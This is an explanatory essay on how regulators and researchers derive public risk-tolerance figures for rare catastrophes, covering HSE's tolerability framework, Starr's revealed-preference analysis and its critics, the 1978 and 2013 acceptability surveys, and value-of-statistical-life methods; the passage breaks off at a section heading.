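# Eliciting the public's tolerance for low-probability catastrophes

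## What a risk-tolerance figure is

A risk-tolerance figure is the highest probability or frequency of a given harm that a society will put up with. Societies need one whenever something useful carries a small chance of killing many people. A chemical plant may explode beside a town, a dam may burst above a valley, and an AI model may contribute to a disaster that its developer never intended. The only way to eliminate such a risk is to give up the thing that creates it, so whoever permits that thing has to decide how small a risk is small enough. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1986) called "How safe is safe enough?" a major policy issue of their decade in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

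For a long time officials let experts decide how much risk was tolerable. In Britain that began to change in 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield reported on his public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. It wrote the document for the general public because it believed that experts alone should not make the final judgement about risks that other people have to bear.

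### Probability, frequency and expected deaths

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either the chance of a bad event or its consequence. HSE gives the example of a spectator who calls a steeplechaser's jump risky because a fall would be nasty, even if it is unlikely. The regulator uses the word more strictly, to mean the probability that a specified bad event will happen within a stated period or result from a stated situation. A figure such as "1 in 10,000" therefore describes a risk only when combined with what happens, how bad it is and over what period. HSE concluded that risk can never be reduced to a single quantity, which complicates any attempt to measure a society's tolerance as one number.

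A frequency is how often an event happens on average, usually per year. A probability is the chance that it happens at least once within some period. For rare events the two are nearly equal over a single year, but they differ over longer periods, because the chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, where *p* is the yearly probability. A "once in 10,000 years" accident can happen sooner than that. With a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, it has about a 0.5% chance of happening within 50 years and about a 63% chance of happening within 10,000.

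An analyst calculates expected deaths per year by multiplying each possible accident's yearly frequency by the number of people it would kill, then adding up the results. Suppose hazard A kills one person every year, and hazard B kills 10,000 people at once, on average once in 10,000 years; each endangers a million people equally.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per event | 1 | 10,000 |
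| Events per year | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of death for each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of no deaths in 50 years | 0% | 99.5% |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | 0 | about 100 |

Expected deaths give the average toll over a very long run, so they are useful for adding hazards together and for comparing a nuclear programme with, say, coal. But people who live beside hazard B never see its average of one death a year. Over 50 years, hazard A kills 50 people, while hazard B almost certainly kills nobody but has a very small chance of killing 10,000. Gough (1990), in *A review of the literature pertaining to 'perceived' risk and 'acceptable' risk*, compares a child learning to ride a bicycle, who has a high chance of a grazed knee, with a skydiver, who has a tiny chance of the parachute failing to open. Multiplying chance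 by harm may give the same result for both, yet Gough thinks it nonsensical to equate them.

Many people regard hazard B as worse than hazard A. HSE suggested that this is partly because a very large accident brings disruption, fear and economic loss along with the deaths, and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered single deaths do not. Some official bodies include this difference in their calculations. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a formula that a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed for the whole country, in which expected deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation must stay below a cap. For an involuntary danger with some benefit, such as living behind a dike, the cap is 10. Hazard A passes with a score of 1, while hazard B scores about 301, roughly 30 times the cap. The committee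 chose the multiplier of three, which does not follow from the calculation of expected deaths.

A count of deaths also leaves out other kinds of harm. HSE pointed to the 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy, which may have damaged many people's health but caused no known deaths. A count also ignores how much life each victim loses. HSE estimated that a typical fatal accident shortens the victim's life by about 35 years, and a cancer from radiation by about 15. Ideally, HSE wanted a broader measure, "detriment", which would multiply all the human, monetary and political damage from an accident by its probability, but it admitted that there was no agreed way to calculate this. Thirteen years later, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) still reported no generally agreed weights for a child's death against an elderly person's, for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or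 for irreversible effects on future generations, so analysts mostly still count deaths.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. TU Delft calculates it as the yearly probability of an accident times the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. If a dike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and the flood would kill one in ten of the people behind it, the individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year.

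The result depends heavily on who counts as exposed. HSE remarked that it would be meaningless to quote a national average of one in twenty million for the risk of dying while hang-gliding, since almost nobody hang-glides. The same goes for hazard B. If only 10,000 people are in danger, rather than a million, and the accident kills them all, each runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. That is a hundred times the figure in the table, although the expected deaths are the same.

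Societal risk is the chance of events that kill many people at once, stated by number of deaths. Engineers usually draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Gough cites an example from the engineer David Okrent. A person rowing across the Atlantic is much more likely to drown than a passenger on an ocean liner, but the liner puts far more people at risk together, so the two group risks may be much closer than the individual risks.

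An example from TU Delft shows how individual risk can stay the same while the total number of deaths rises. Suppose each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the country can expect 0.01 deaths a year. With 10 million, it can expect 100, and the public may well be indignant. Those 100 people die in separate accidents, so the example concerns total deaths more than societal risk in the narrow sense, but it does explain why regulators want more than one measure. A limit on individual risk is meant to ensure fairness. It protects the household closest to a plant, but it doesn't restrict the number of households or plants. A limit on societal risk restricts large accidents, though a few people could still bear most of the danger. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* covers about 25 measures,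 some of them economic.

### Acceptable and tolerable risk

In HSE's usage, people *accept* a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty well as it is. They *tolerate* a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and still want it kept under review and reduced where possible. HSE put the upper limit of acceptable individual risk at about 1 in a million a year, roughly the chance of electrocution at home, and the upper limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public near a large industrial plant at 1 in 10,000 a year. Between these limits, the operator has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

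A risk-tolerance figure is the highest level of risk a person would put up with. It's easy to get a lower figure by mistake, the level below which the person would stop thinking about the danger. Somebody who answers a survey with "one in a million" may mean this lower level, and the most they would tolerate might be a hundred times higher.

Gough also concludes from the literature that only options, not risks, can be acceptable. People deciding on a power station weigh its electricity and its dangers against whatever they would otherwise have to build. If that's right, a tolerance figure applies only to the choice that produced it, and using it for another technology needs justification. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it means that society as a whole is willing to live with it, which does not imply that everyone would agree to have the risk imposed on them.

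### Description, price and limit

People use risk-tolerance figures for at least three different jobs, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A risk-tolerance figure can describe what people in fact tolerate, in which case it is true or false and evidence can correct it. For example, HSE concluded from accident statistics that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 is the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accept.

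A figure can be a price, meaning how much people or governments will pay to reduce a risk by a given amount. Economists usually state it as the value of a statistical life. At an invented price of £2 million for each death avoided, a device that halves either hazard A or hazard B is worth up to £1 million a year, because it prevents half an expected death a year. The price does not limit the risk that any one person can face. Suppose that hazard A falls entirely on a street of 100 people, giving each of them a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it every year, and that the device costs £5 million a year. At £2 million per death avoided, the device costs more than it is worth, so nobody fits it and each resident still faces the same risk. HSE objected to relying on this sort of criterion alone because it sets no upper limit on risk, and HSE believed that society regards some risks as unacceptable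 whatever the benefits.

A figure can also be a binding limit. A limit is a decision, so someone with authority must make it, and accident statistics cannot show it to be false. Who has that authority is unsettled in Britain. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for the tolerability of risk. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes the Treasury as saying that the government is taking forward all of the review's recommendations, with the reforms due by the end of 2027.

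HSE's own documents show how it turned descriptions of accepted risk into limits. HSE observed that 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted, then found it "reasonable to adopt" the same number as the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk. It based its criterion for large accidents on a single case, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE studied the site, Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. From this HSE derived a general rule for major industrial sites that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

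None of this makes the limits bad. But imposing a level of risk on people because they already live with it needs a justification that the statistics don't provide. People may live with a danger because they have never heard of it or have no say in it. HSE described the risk to Britain from existing reactors, including French ones across the Channel, as "one which exists and is accepted", though it's hard to see how the British public could have accepted or refused a French reactor.

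People can also treat a published figure more rigidly than its publisher intended. HSE insisted that its numbers were guidelines to be used with common sense, not rigid benchmarks. But according to the safety consultants Burnup and Smith, industry widely uses the same document to set the boundaries between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk.

### Ways of getting a figure from the public

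There are five main ways to turn the public's judgement into a figure, and each depends on a view of what counts as evidence of tolerance.

- Researchers can read tolerance from behaviour, on the view that the risks people already run or live with show what they will put up with.
- They can ask people directly, on the view that a stated judgement is better evidence than behaviour that may come from ignorance or lack of choice.
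- Economists can work out what people would pay for a small cut in danger, on the view that a preference shows itself in what somebody gives up for it.
- A regulator can draft a limit and invite comments, on the view that the public's response to a concrete proposal, after experts have done the technical work, is the evidence that matters.
- An organiser can bring together a panel of lay people, usually chosen by lot, on the view that only a judgement formed after hearing evidence and arguing about it deserves much weight.

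Some critics reject the whole exercise and hold that nobody should seek such a number from the public.

The methods also differ in whose tolerance they measure. Gough notes that statistics of behaviour give a figure for society directly, whereas questions give individual answers that someone then has to combine. HSE's research report *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* describes society as a set of diverse groups whose concerns about risk commonly conflict. An average across such groups could be a level of risk that none of them would choose.

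Supporters of the different methods disagree most on four points. First, they dispute whether people can give meaningful answers about probabilities as small as one in a million. Second, they dispute whether dread or the size of an accident justifies a stricter limit than expected deaths would suggest, as in the disagreement over hazards A and B. Third, some people refuse to trade lives against benefits at any rate, and it is unclear whether an analyst should treat that refusal as an answer or as a failure to answer. Fourth, it is doubtful that a scale of deaths per year can apply to irreversible losses, up to human extinction.

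## Reading tolerance from behaviour, or asking people how safe is safe enough

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published "Social benefit versus technological risk" in *Science*. He compared the deaths caused by familiar activities such as driving, flying and electricity supply with their benefits, and looked for a rule connecting the two. Preferences inferred this way, from what people do or already live with, are called revealed preferences. In 1978 a group of psychologists instead asked people directly how safe such activities ought to be. The answers to such questions are called expressed preferences. Starr and the psychologists both wanted to know how safe is safe enough, but neither's numbers have held up very well.

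### The case for trusting behaviour

According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed society has arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. The assumption is more plausible than it may sound. If cars killed more people than the public would tolerate, some drivers would give up driving, voters would demand lower speed limits, and manufacturers would find that safer cars sell better. If cars were much safer than people cared about, people would resent the expense and drive faster. After several decades of these adjustments, the remaining death rate should be roughly what people will accept in order to drive.

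Behaviour also has an advantage over questionnaires because people bear the consequences of their choices, as someone who buys a motorcycle does. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, severely criticised Starr's results but granted that his method uses real decisions and avoids the artificiality of the laboratory. National accident records also cover the whole population, including people who would never fill in a survey.

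Otway and Cohen quote two assumptions that Starr himself stated. The first is that accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns of deaths in the public use of technology. The second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be used for prediction.

### How Starr measured risk and benefit

Starr measured an activity's risk as deaths per hour of exposure. If 10,000 people each fly gliders for 100 hours a year, they fly a million hours in total, so one death a year means a risk of one in a million per hour.

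The choice of hours affects the result. HSE's yearly limit, for example, is ten times as high for workers as for people who live near a plant. But a worker spends perhaps 2,000 hours a year on the job, while a neighbour who never leaves home is exposed for all 8,760, so the worker's limit per hour is about 44 times the neighbour's.

Starr measured benefit as a sum of money per person per year. He used the average participant's spending for activities that people choose, and the contribution to a person's income for those that society imposes. To value electricity, he estimated how far national income per head would fall without it. He assumed that 35% of the energy used in the United States went into making electricity and used the correlation between energy use and national income to reach a figure of about $1,000 a person, almost a quarter of income per head at the time.

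He then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic axes, with one line for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. He drew three conclusions, although he mostly called them "interesting points".

Starr first concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the third power of benefit, so that people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He saw this pattern both across activities and in miners' wages and accident rates. From the gap between the lines for voluntary and involuntary activities, he inferred that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. If disease kills about one person in a hundred every year, that risk is about one in a million per hour.

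### Refitting the curves

Otway and Cohen used Starr's data and methods of calculation, except that they split miners' wages into basic pay and danger money. They used a computer to determine the exponents.

| Data | Starr's exponent | Otway and Cohen's exponent | Increase in risk when benefit doubles, on their fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 3 | about 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
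| Involuntary activities | 3 | 6 | 64 times |

The mining result changed because Starr had treated the whole wage as payment for danger. A miner who faced no danger would still earn a basic wage, which Otway and Cohen put at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. If, hypothetically, one mine paid an extra 70 cents an hour for danger and another, twice as dangerous, paid an extra $1.40, danger money would rise in proportion to risk. But total wages would rise only from $2.70 to $3.40, or 26%, and since 1.26 cubed is 2, a graph of risk against total wages would show a cube law. That law would come from including the basic wage, not from anyone's attitude to danger.

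Otway and Cohen's correction is rough too. They cite manuals of wage administration, according to which danger accounts for at most 10% of pay. If so, a miner with a basic wage of $2.00 an hour can't be earning more than about 22 cents an hour for danger, and anything above that must be pay for something else. They also found that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though the small mines had more accidents. Connoly and Mazur (1971), whom they cite, added other kinds of mining and more American states to the data, and saw no good reason to infer a cube law or any other relationship.

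For involuntary activities, Starr fitted his line to four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had given natural hazards no benefit, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted a curve to the other three, in which risk rose with the sixth power of benefit. They thought so few points could not justify fitting any curve, because moving one would change the result drastically, so they did not offer the sixth power as a better law.

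If the exponents differ, the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on the level of benefit. On Otway and Cohen's curves, the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of about 18 every time the benefit doubles. A ratio of 1,000 at one level of benefit would fall to 1 at about five times that benefit, and beyond that people would seem to accept more involuntary risk than voluntary. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio taken from these data speculative.

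The figure for electricity is also shaky. Otway and Cohen tried another reasonable method, dividing the total product of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries by the population, and got about $100 a person instead of $1,000. They didn't claim that either number was correct. But under a cube law, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, which is the distance between Starr's two lines. The same death rate that puts electricity on the involuntary line at $1,000 would therefore put it on the voluntary line at $100.

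The disease yardstick depended mainly on graphs of how activities had developed over time. As more Americans travelled by car, the risk per hour fell and then settled slightly below the risk from disease. Starr thought that this "probably represents a true societal judgment", since most of the population was travelling by car by then. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income had risen about fourfold, after inflation, while participation in motoring rose about sevenfold, so perhaps more people drove because they could afford a car. The risk may have settled near that of disease by coincidence, and Starr did not claim to have shown a cause.

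### Starr's replies, and the problem of choice

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked Starr's article in his newspaper column in January 1970, objecting in particular to a calculation about nuclear power. Starr had counted four deaths a year for every conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and Lederberg understood him to be using that number as a standard for reactors. By that standard, if a reactor catastrophe caused ten fatal cancers among a million people, a reactor could have one every two and a half years. The owners would need the reactor to last at least 30 years to recover their investment, so their financial interest would limit catastrophes more strictly than the safety standard would.

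Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions. The calculation left out fetal injuries and genetic mutations, and scientists did not know whether there would be five cancers or five hundred. He also denied that the two kinds of power station had passed through the same kind of market. He could reduce his own risk of electrocution by paying for safe wiring and looking after his appliances, but he could escape a nuclear accident only by emigrating, and he was not sure where he would go.

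Starr replied by letter within a week (1970). He said he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk to understand the values implicit in it, not to establish or advocate any criteria or to promote nuclear power. He had stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory, and he said that counting deaths was only the first phase of what should become a fuller study. His calculation about reactors was meant to show that protecting a large investment may require more safety than the public would require. He dismissed the point about household wiring because homes use electricity in the same way whatever generates it, but he agreed that it bore on the difference between voluntary and involuntary exposure, which he called a principal point of his article.

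This is a good defence against the charge that Starr had written a safety standard. Otway and Cohen accepted much of it, and blamed later readers for treating his results as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. It does less to defend the results as a description, because Otway and Cohen provided strong evidence that the numerical part was wrong. Starr had also assumed that past preferences last long enough to predict future ones, which Otway and Cohen doubted because technology was changing society so quickly.

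Lederberg's complaint about choice damages the trial-and-error argument more than the letter suggests. The argument depends on people being able to resist a risk that is too high. A skier can stop skiing, but a household beside a reactor may be unable to afford to move, and its neighbours may never get a vote on the reactor. The risks they live with could then reflect who had power over the decision rather than what the people in danger accepted.

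### Risks that people misjudge

Behaviour can reveal tolerance only if people have some idea of the risks they are running. A central objection from Otway and Cohen was that people act on the danger they perceive, but statistics record only the actual danger. They added that people take some risks for prestige and may hardly think about the physical danger.

Seat belts show the difficulty. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, reported that fewer than 20% of people in private vehicles in the United States wore belts, although every car had them. Motor vehicles had killed 47,700 Americans in 1977, or about 1 in 4,600 of the population. An analyst following Starr would conclude that drivers tolerate the extra danger to avoid a minor nuisance. Kunreuther cited laboratory studies suggesting instead that people consider an accident too unlikely to worry about. If so, they have left the risk out of the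 decision, and their behaviour doesn't show how much of it they would tolerate.

One can overstate how ignorant people are about risk. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths from various hazards are somewhat like the technical estimates. But somebody may know roughly how many people die on the roads and still think tomorrow's drive to work is perfectly safe.

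### The 1978 survey

Doubts about revealed preferences led Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs to ask people directly instead. For their 1978 study they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon and questioned them on 30 activities and technologies, from skiing, food colouring and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and followed its instructions as closely as they could, so their account shows how the questions worked.

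Some participants judged the risk of dying from each activity, and others judged its benefit to society. The researchers told each group to ignore what the other was judging. Participants ranked the 30 activities, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an activity that seemed five times as risky as the least risky one got 50.

Participants then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity. Participants who thought the risk too high wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who thought it needlessly low wrote how many times riskier it could be.

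Each answer gave an adjustment factor. "Five times safer" is a factor of 5, "acceptable" is 1, and "could be twice as risky" is one half. The researchers averaged the factors across participants and divided the perceived risk by the average. An activity with a risk score of 50 and an average factor of 5 therefore has an acceptable risk of 10.

Participants judged the current risk too high in about half of all cases, acceptable in 40% and lower than necessary in 10%. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society has already found the best balance, because there should then be no widespread demand for more safety. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* concludes that people are not satisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits.

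The scores for current risk had little relation to the scores for benefit. After adjustment, activities with greater benefits tended to have higher acceptable risks, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had judged risk first and 0.31 among those who had judged benefit first. So these people seemed to endorse the exchange of risk for benefit that Starr had described, but to think that society had not made it on the right terms.

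The relation was weak, however. Correlations of that size mean differences in benefit account for only 18% and 10% of the differences in acceptable risk. With 30 activities, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.31 about one time in ten.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

Fischhoff and his colleagues described their participants as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group". The study had 76 such participants, all from one state, so its results do not establish what Americans in general tolerated in 1978. The proportion of risks judged too high is a particularly doubtful estimate for the country, since another group might have demanded much less safety.

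Participants could also ask for more safety without giving anything up. The instructions reminded them that restrictions have costs, and compared the task to voting on legislation about nuclear power or handguns. But nobody was told what it would cost to make cars five times safer, or had to pay for it. Participants judged half of the risks too high, which may show real dissatisfaction, or only that people like safety when it is free. Economists tried to remove this ambiguity by asking people what they would give up for a reduction in risk.

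Participants were also not asked to make a particular decision. Someone who wanted nuclear power to be ten times safer did not have to say whether a coal plant should replace it in the meantime. If people accept options rather than risks, that answer is hard to interpret.

The survey also measured something different from Starr's statistics. Starr counted deaths per hour of exposure, while the participants scored each activity's risk to society, on a scale whose only fixed point was the least risky item on the list. Mountain climbing could be extremely dangerous per hour and still get a modest score because few people climb. A correlation between such scores and benefit therefore supports Starr only in a general way and cannot confirm an exponent.

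The scores are not yearly probabilities, so they don't give a risk-tolerance figure directly, but one could get one by applying the adjustment factor to real statistics. If 1 person in 10,000 dies on the roads each year and people want driving to be five times safer, the acceptable risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year. That would be the level at which people stop wanting to pay for more safety, and they might tolerate considerably more risk before they gave up their cars.

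### Repeating the survey 35 years later

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber used the same 30 activities with 83 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They removed eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, leaving 42 who judged benefits and 33 who judged risks. The study took about 90 minutes and paid $3. The participants were more varied than the League members, and Fox-Glassman and Weber considered them reasonably representative of the country in education and other respects, though the group leaned towards the Democrats.

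| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk judged too high | 50% | 25.8% |
| Current risk judged acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with adjustment factor | 0.66 and 0.75 | 0.19 and 0.25 |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit | 0.31 and 0.42 | −0.12 and −0.19 |

People still ranked the activities in much the same order, with a rank correlation between the two studies of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were still unrelated. The characteristics of the activities, such as how much people dread them and how well they understand them, again reduced to two broad factors.

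The findings that matter most for tolerance did not hold. Respondents now judged the current risk acceptable in most cases, and the level of risk they considered acceptable no longer rose with benefit. The two negative correlations were too weak to suggest that the relation had reversed.

Fox-Glassman and Weber thought many of the risks had become more acceptable because they had fallen. For example, smoking rates in the United States dropped from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, and deaths from firearms fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. They acknowledged that the League members may instead have had stricter standards. People may also have got used to the dangers. Comparing two small and different groups cannot separate these explanations, and Fox-Glassman and Weber kept most of their comparisons qualitative.

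There are also reasons to be cautious about the missing relation between acceptable risk and benefit. Some of the 2013 adjustment factors are very odd. Those who had judged risk gave handguns the highest risk score of all, 77, but an adjustment factor of only 1.1, so on average they wanted almost no change. Smoking had a factor of 1.0. Skiing, with a risk score of 29, supposedly needed to be 12 times safer. Half of the group called skiing too risky and the rest were content, so for the average to reach 12, the dissatisfied half must typically have asked for it to be about 150 times safer. It's hard to believe that this reflects a considered view of skiing. Since acceptable risk is perceived risk divided by these factors, any fault in them could hide a relation with benefit. The task may have been too hard. It proved so tiring in a pilot that Fox-Glassman and Weber broke it into blocks of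 six items.

Participants also agreed least on the adjustment factors, which express how far the risk of each activity should fall. On a scale from 0 (no agreement about the order of the items) to 1 (complete agreement), the 2013 participants reached 0.50 for benefit and 0.37 for risk, but only 0.21 and 0.28 for the adjustment factor in the two groups.

### How much does voluntariness matter?

Most people would probably let a skier take a risk that they would not let a chemical company impose on a village. Otway and Cohen shared this intuition and thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important to acceptance, but they objected to quantifying the effect.

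One difficulty is deciding which risks are voluntary. Motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power were the three activities that Starr both classed as involuntary and assigned a benefit. The 2013 participants rated 30 activities from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). They gave motor vehicles 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint, while electric power got 4.24 and nuclear power 5.08. If Starr had used their classification, only electric power would have stayed on his involuntary line. Motor vehicles are a borderline case anyway, because commuters with no bus and pedestrians hit by cars have little choice about the risk.

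Voluntariness is also hard to separate from other characteristics of a risk. In the 2013 ratings, activities that people considered involuntary also tended to be ones they considered uncontrollable, with a correlation of 0.80. These activities also tended to be newer and less well understood by the people exposed to them. Accident statistics that show more deaths from voluntary activities could therefore reflect a tolerance for risks that people control or know well. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* concludes from surveys of expressed preferences that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe all seem to influence acceptance, whereas Starr had treated voluntariness as the key.

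Even for perceived risk, the size of the effect was not consistent across the two surveys. In 1978 the correlation between perceived risk and involuntariness was just 0.08. In 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other characteristics constant, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale was associated with about ten more points of perceived risk. Each step was also associated with nearly 16 more points of benefit, perhaps because societies are more willing to impose a technology when it is very useful. This link with benefit makes Starr's comparison harder, because he needed voluntary and involuntary activities with equal benefits.

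A regulator can still have good reason to set a stricter limit for people who did not choose a risk. Consent matters to many people, and those who cannot leave need more protection. But the evidence does not support any particular multiplier, and certainly not 1,000.

### What the exchange settled

Otway and Cohen's reanalysis is enough to rule out basing limits on Starr's exponents or his thousandfold gap. The surveys also show that people can live with a risk without approving of it, since even in 2013 they called about a quarter of the current risks too high. This problem also affects HSE's limit for workers, which rests on a simpler form of Starr's inference.

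Researchers have not settled how far trial and error brings risks into line with what people want. Starr's supporters could argue that "acceptable" judgments rose between 1978 and 2013 because the public demanded more safety, got some and became more content. But these judgments would also have risen if people had resigned themselves to the remaining dangers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question comparable groups repeatedly while some risks fell and others stayed the same.

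Starr's method can also miss the risk of rare catastrophes. Hazard B, the accident in the previous section, kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Fifty years of records would almost certainly show no deaths from it, and an analyst who relied on those records would put the risk at zero. Researchers can at least use a survey to ask about an accident that has never happened. But neither the 1978 study nor its repetition gave participants a probability, so we can't tell from their answers whether people would tolerate such an accident at 1 in 10,000 a year and refuse it at 1 in 1,000.

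## Deriving a figure from willingness to pay

People who want safer roads also want quicker journeys, lower taxes and money for other things. Economists such as Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes in Britain, and Kip Viscusi and James Hammitt in the United States, think governments should decide how much safety to buy based on how people trade off these wants. If a safety measure costs people more than they are willing to pay for it, buying it leaves them worse off by their own standards. The psychologists did not ask people to make this trade-off in their 1978 survey.

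*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how economists in 1950s Britain valued a road death mainly by what the victim would have produced minus what they would have consumed. The death of a pensioner could then count as a saving. In 1967 the economist Dawson avoided this result by setting a minimum of £5,000 per death, arguing that a society which supports its pensioners must value their survival. Critics in the 1960s rejected the whole approach, arguing that most people avoid danger because they don't want to die, rather than to protect their future output. They wanted officials to use the amounts that people would themselves pay for safety instead.

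### From a payment to a price

The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in probability

If people would pay £20 on average to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the value of preventing one death is £20 ÷ 0.00001, or £2 million. A group of 100,000 such people would pay £2 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The actual number prevented might be zero or more than one, and nobody can know in advance whose death the money will prevent.

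HM Treasury, in *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, calls this quantity the value of a prevented fatality. The Treasury warns against treating it as the value of a person's life, since it applies only to small changes in risk, and officials are not supposed to use it in an emergency or a rescue. The restriction to small changes matters because, at the same rate, a cut of 1 in 10 would be worth £200,000, which many people who would happily pay £20 do not have.

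### How a price becomes a tolerated level

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. Its expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. Equipment that halves the chance of the accident prevents 0.005 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £10,000 a year. If the equipment costs £100,000 a year, the economist advises against buying it, and society tolerates the risk.

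The same calculation gives the frequency at which halving the risk stops being worthwhile. If *C* is the yearly cost of the equipment, *N* the number of deaths in the accident and *V* the value of a statistical life, that frequency is 2*C* ÷ (*N* × *V*). For an accident that kills 100 people, with *V* at £2 million:

| Yearly cost of halving the risk | Yearly frequency below which the measure is not worth its cost |
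|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| £10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| £100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| £1 million | 1 in 100 |

The tolerated frequency varies a thousandfold across the rows, although the accident and the public's preferences are the same in each. So willingness to pay provides a rule for when to stop spending on each project, but not a limit that applies to every plant. Economists regard this as a strength, because money that buys little safety at one plant may buy a lot elsewhere. It also fits Gough's view that people accept options rather than risks.

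British operators must go further than the table suggests, because ALARP excuses them from a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Jones-Lee and Spackman report the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb for the ratio of cost to benefit that operators should accept. It is between 1 and 2 for low individual risks with no wider social consequences, 3 for low individual risks with some wider consequences, and between 3 and 10 when individual risk is high. At a ratio of 10, the plant would have to spend up to £100,000 a year to halve its risk, and every frequency in the table would fall tenfold. The legal test dates from 1949, and official values of safety are now about 40 times higher in real terms than in the 1950s. These values are already meant to reflect the public's preferences, so it's not obvious why operators should still multiply them.

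### Asking for a sum of money

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a good that people cannot buy in a shop and ask how much they would pay for it. In 1982 interviewers working for Britain's Department of Transport put two such questions to a national sample of 1,103 people. One question was about a coach journey abroad, on which the standard coach carried an 8 in 100,000 risk of death. The respondent's employer, say, had already paid the fare, and the respondent said how much extra they would pay for a safer coach. The other was about a safety feature for a car, when the average yearly risk of dying on the road was 10 in 100,000. The answers implied these values of a statistical life, in 1982 prices:

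| Cut in the risk of death | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Coach, 4 in 100,000 | £1.60 million | £1.24 million |
| Coach, 7 in 100,000 | £1.39 million | £0.72 million |
| Car, 2 in 100,000 | £2.21 million | £0.77 million |
| Car, 5 in 100,000 | £1.21 million | £0.50 million |

The value in each column falls as the reduction in risk gets larger, because many respondents offered nearly the same sum for a large reduction as for a small one. For the car, a reduction two and a half times as large raised the average payment by only about 37%. If people had a settled price for small risks, the values within each column would be roughly equal.

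Officials also had to choose an average. The mean reflects what the whole group would pay, while the median is the amount that half the group would pay. The department asked Dalvi, an economist, to review the evidence. He updated the medians to £890,000 but recommended only £500,000. He warned that the higher figure would probably alter how much weight road planners gave to safety compared with faster journeys. The department adopted £500,000 in 1988. Officials had largely protected the existing balance between speed and safety, even though willingness to pay was supposed to let the public decide it.

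### Choices and gambles

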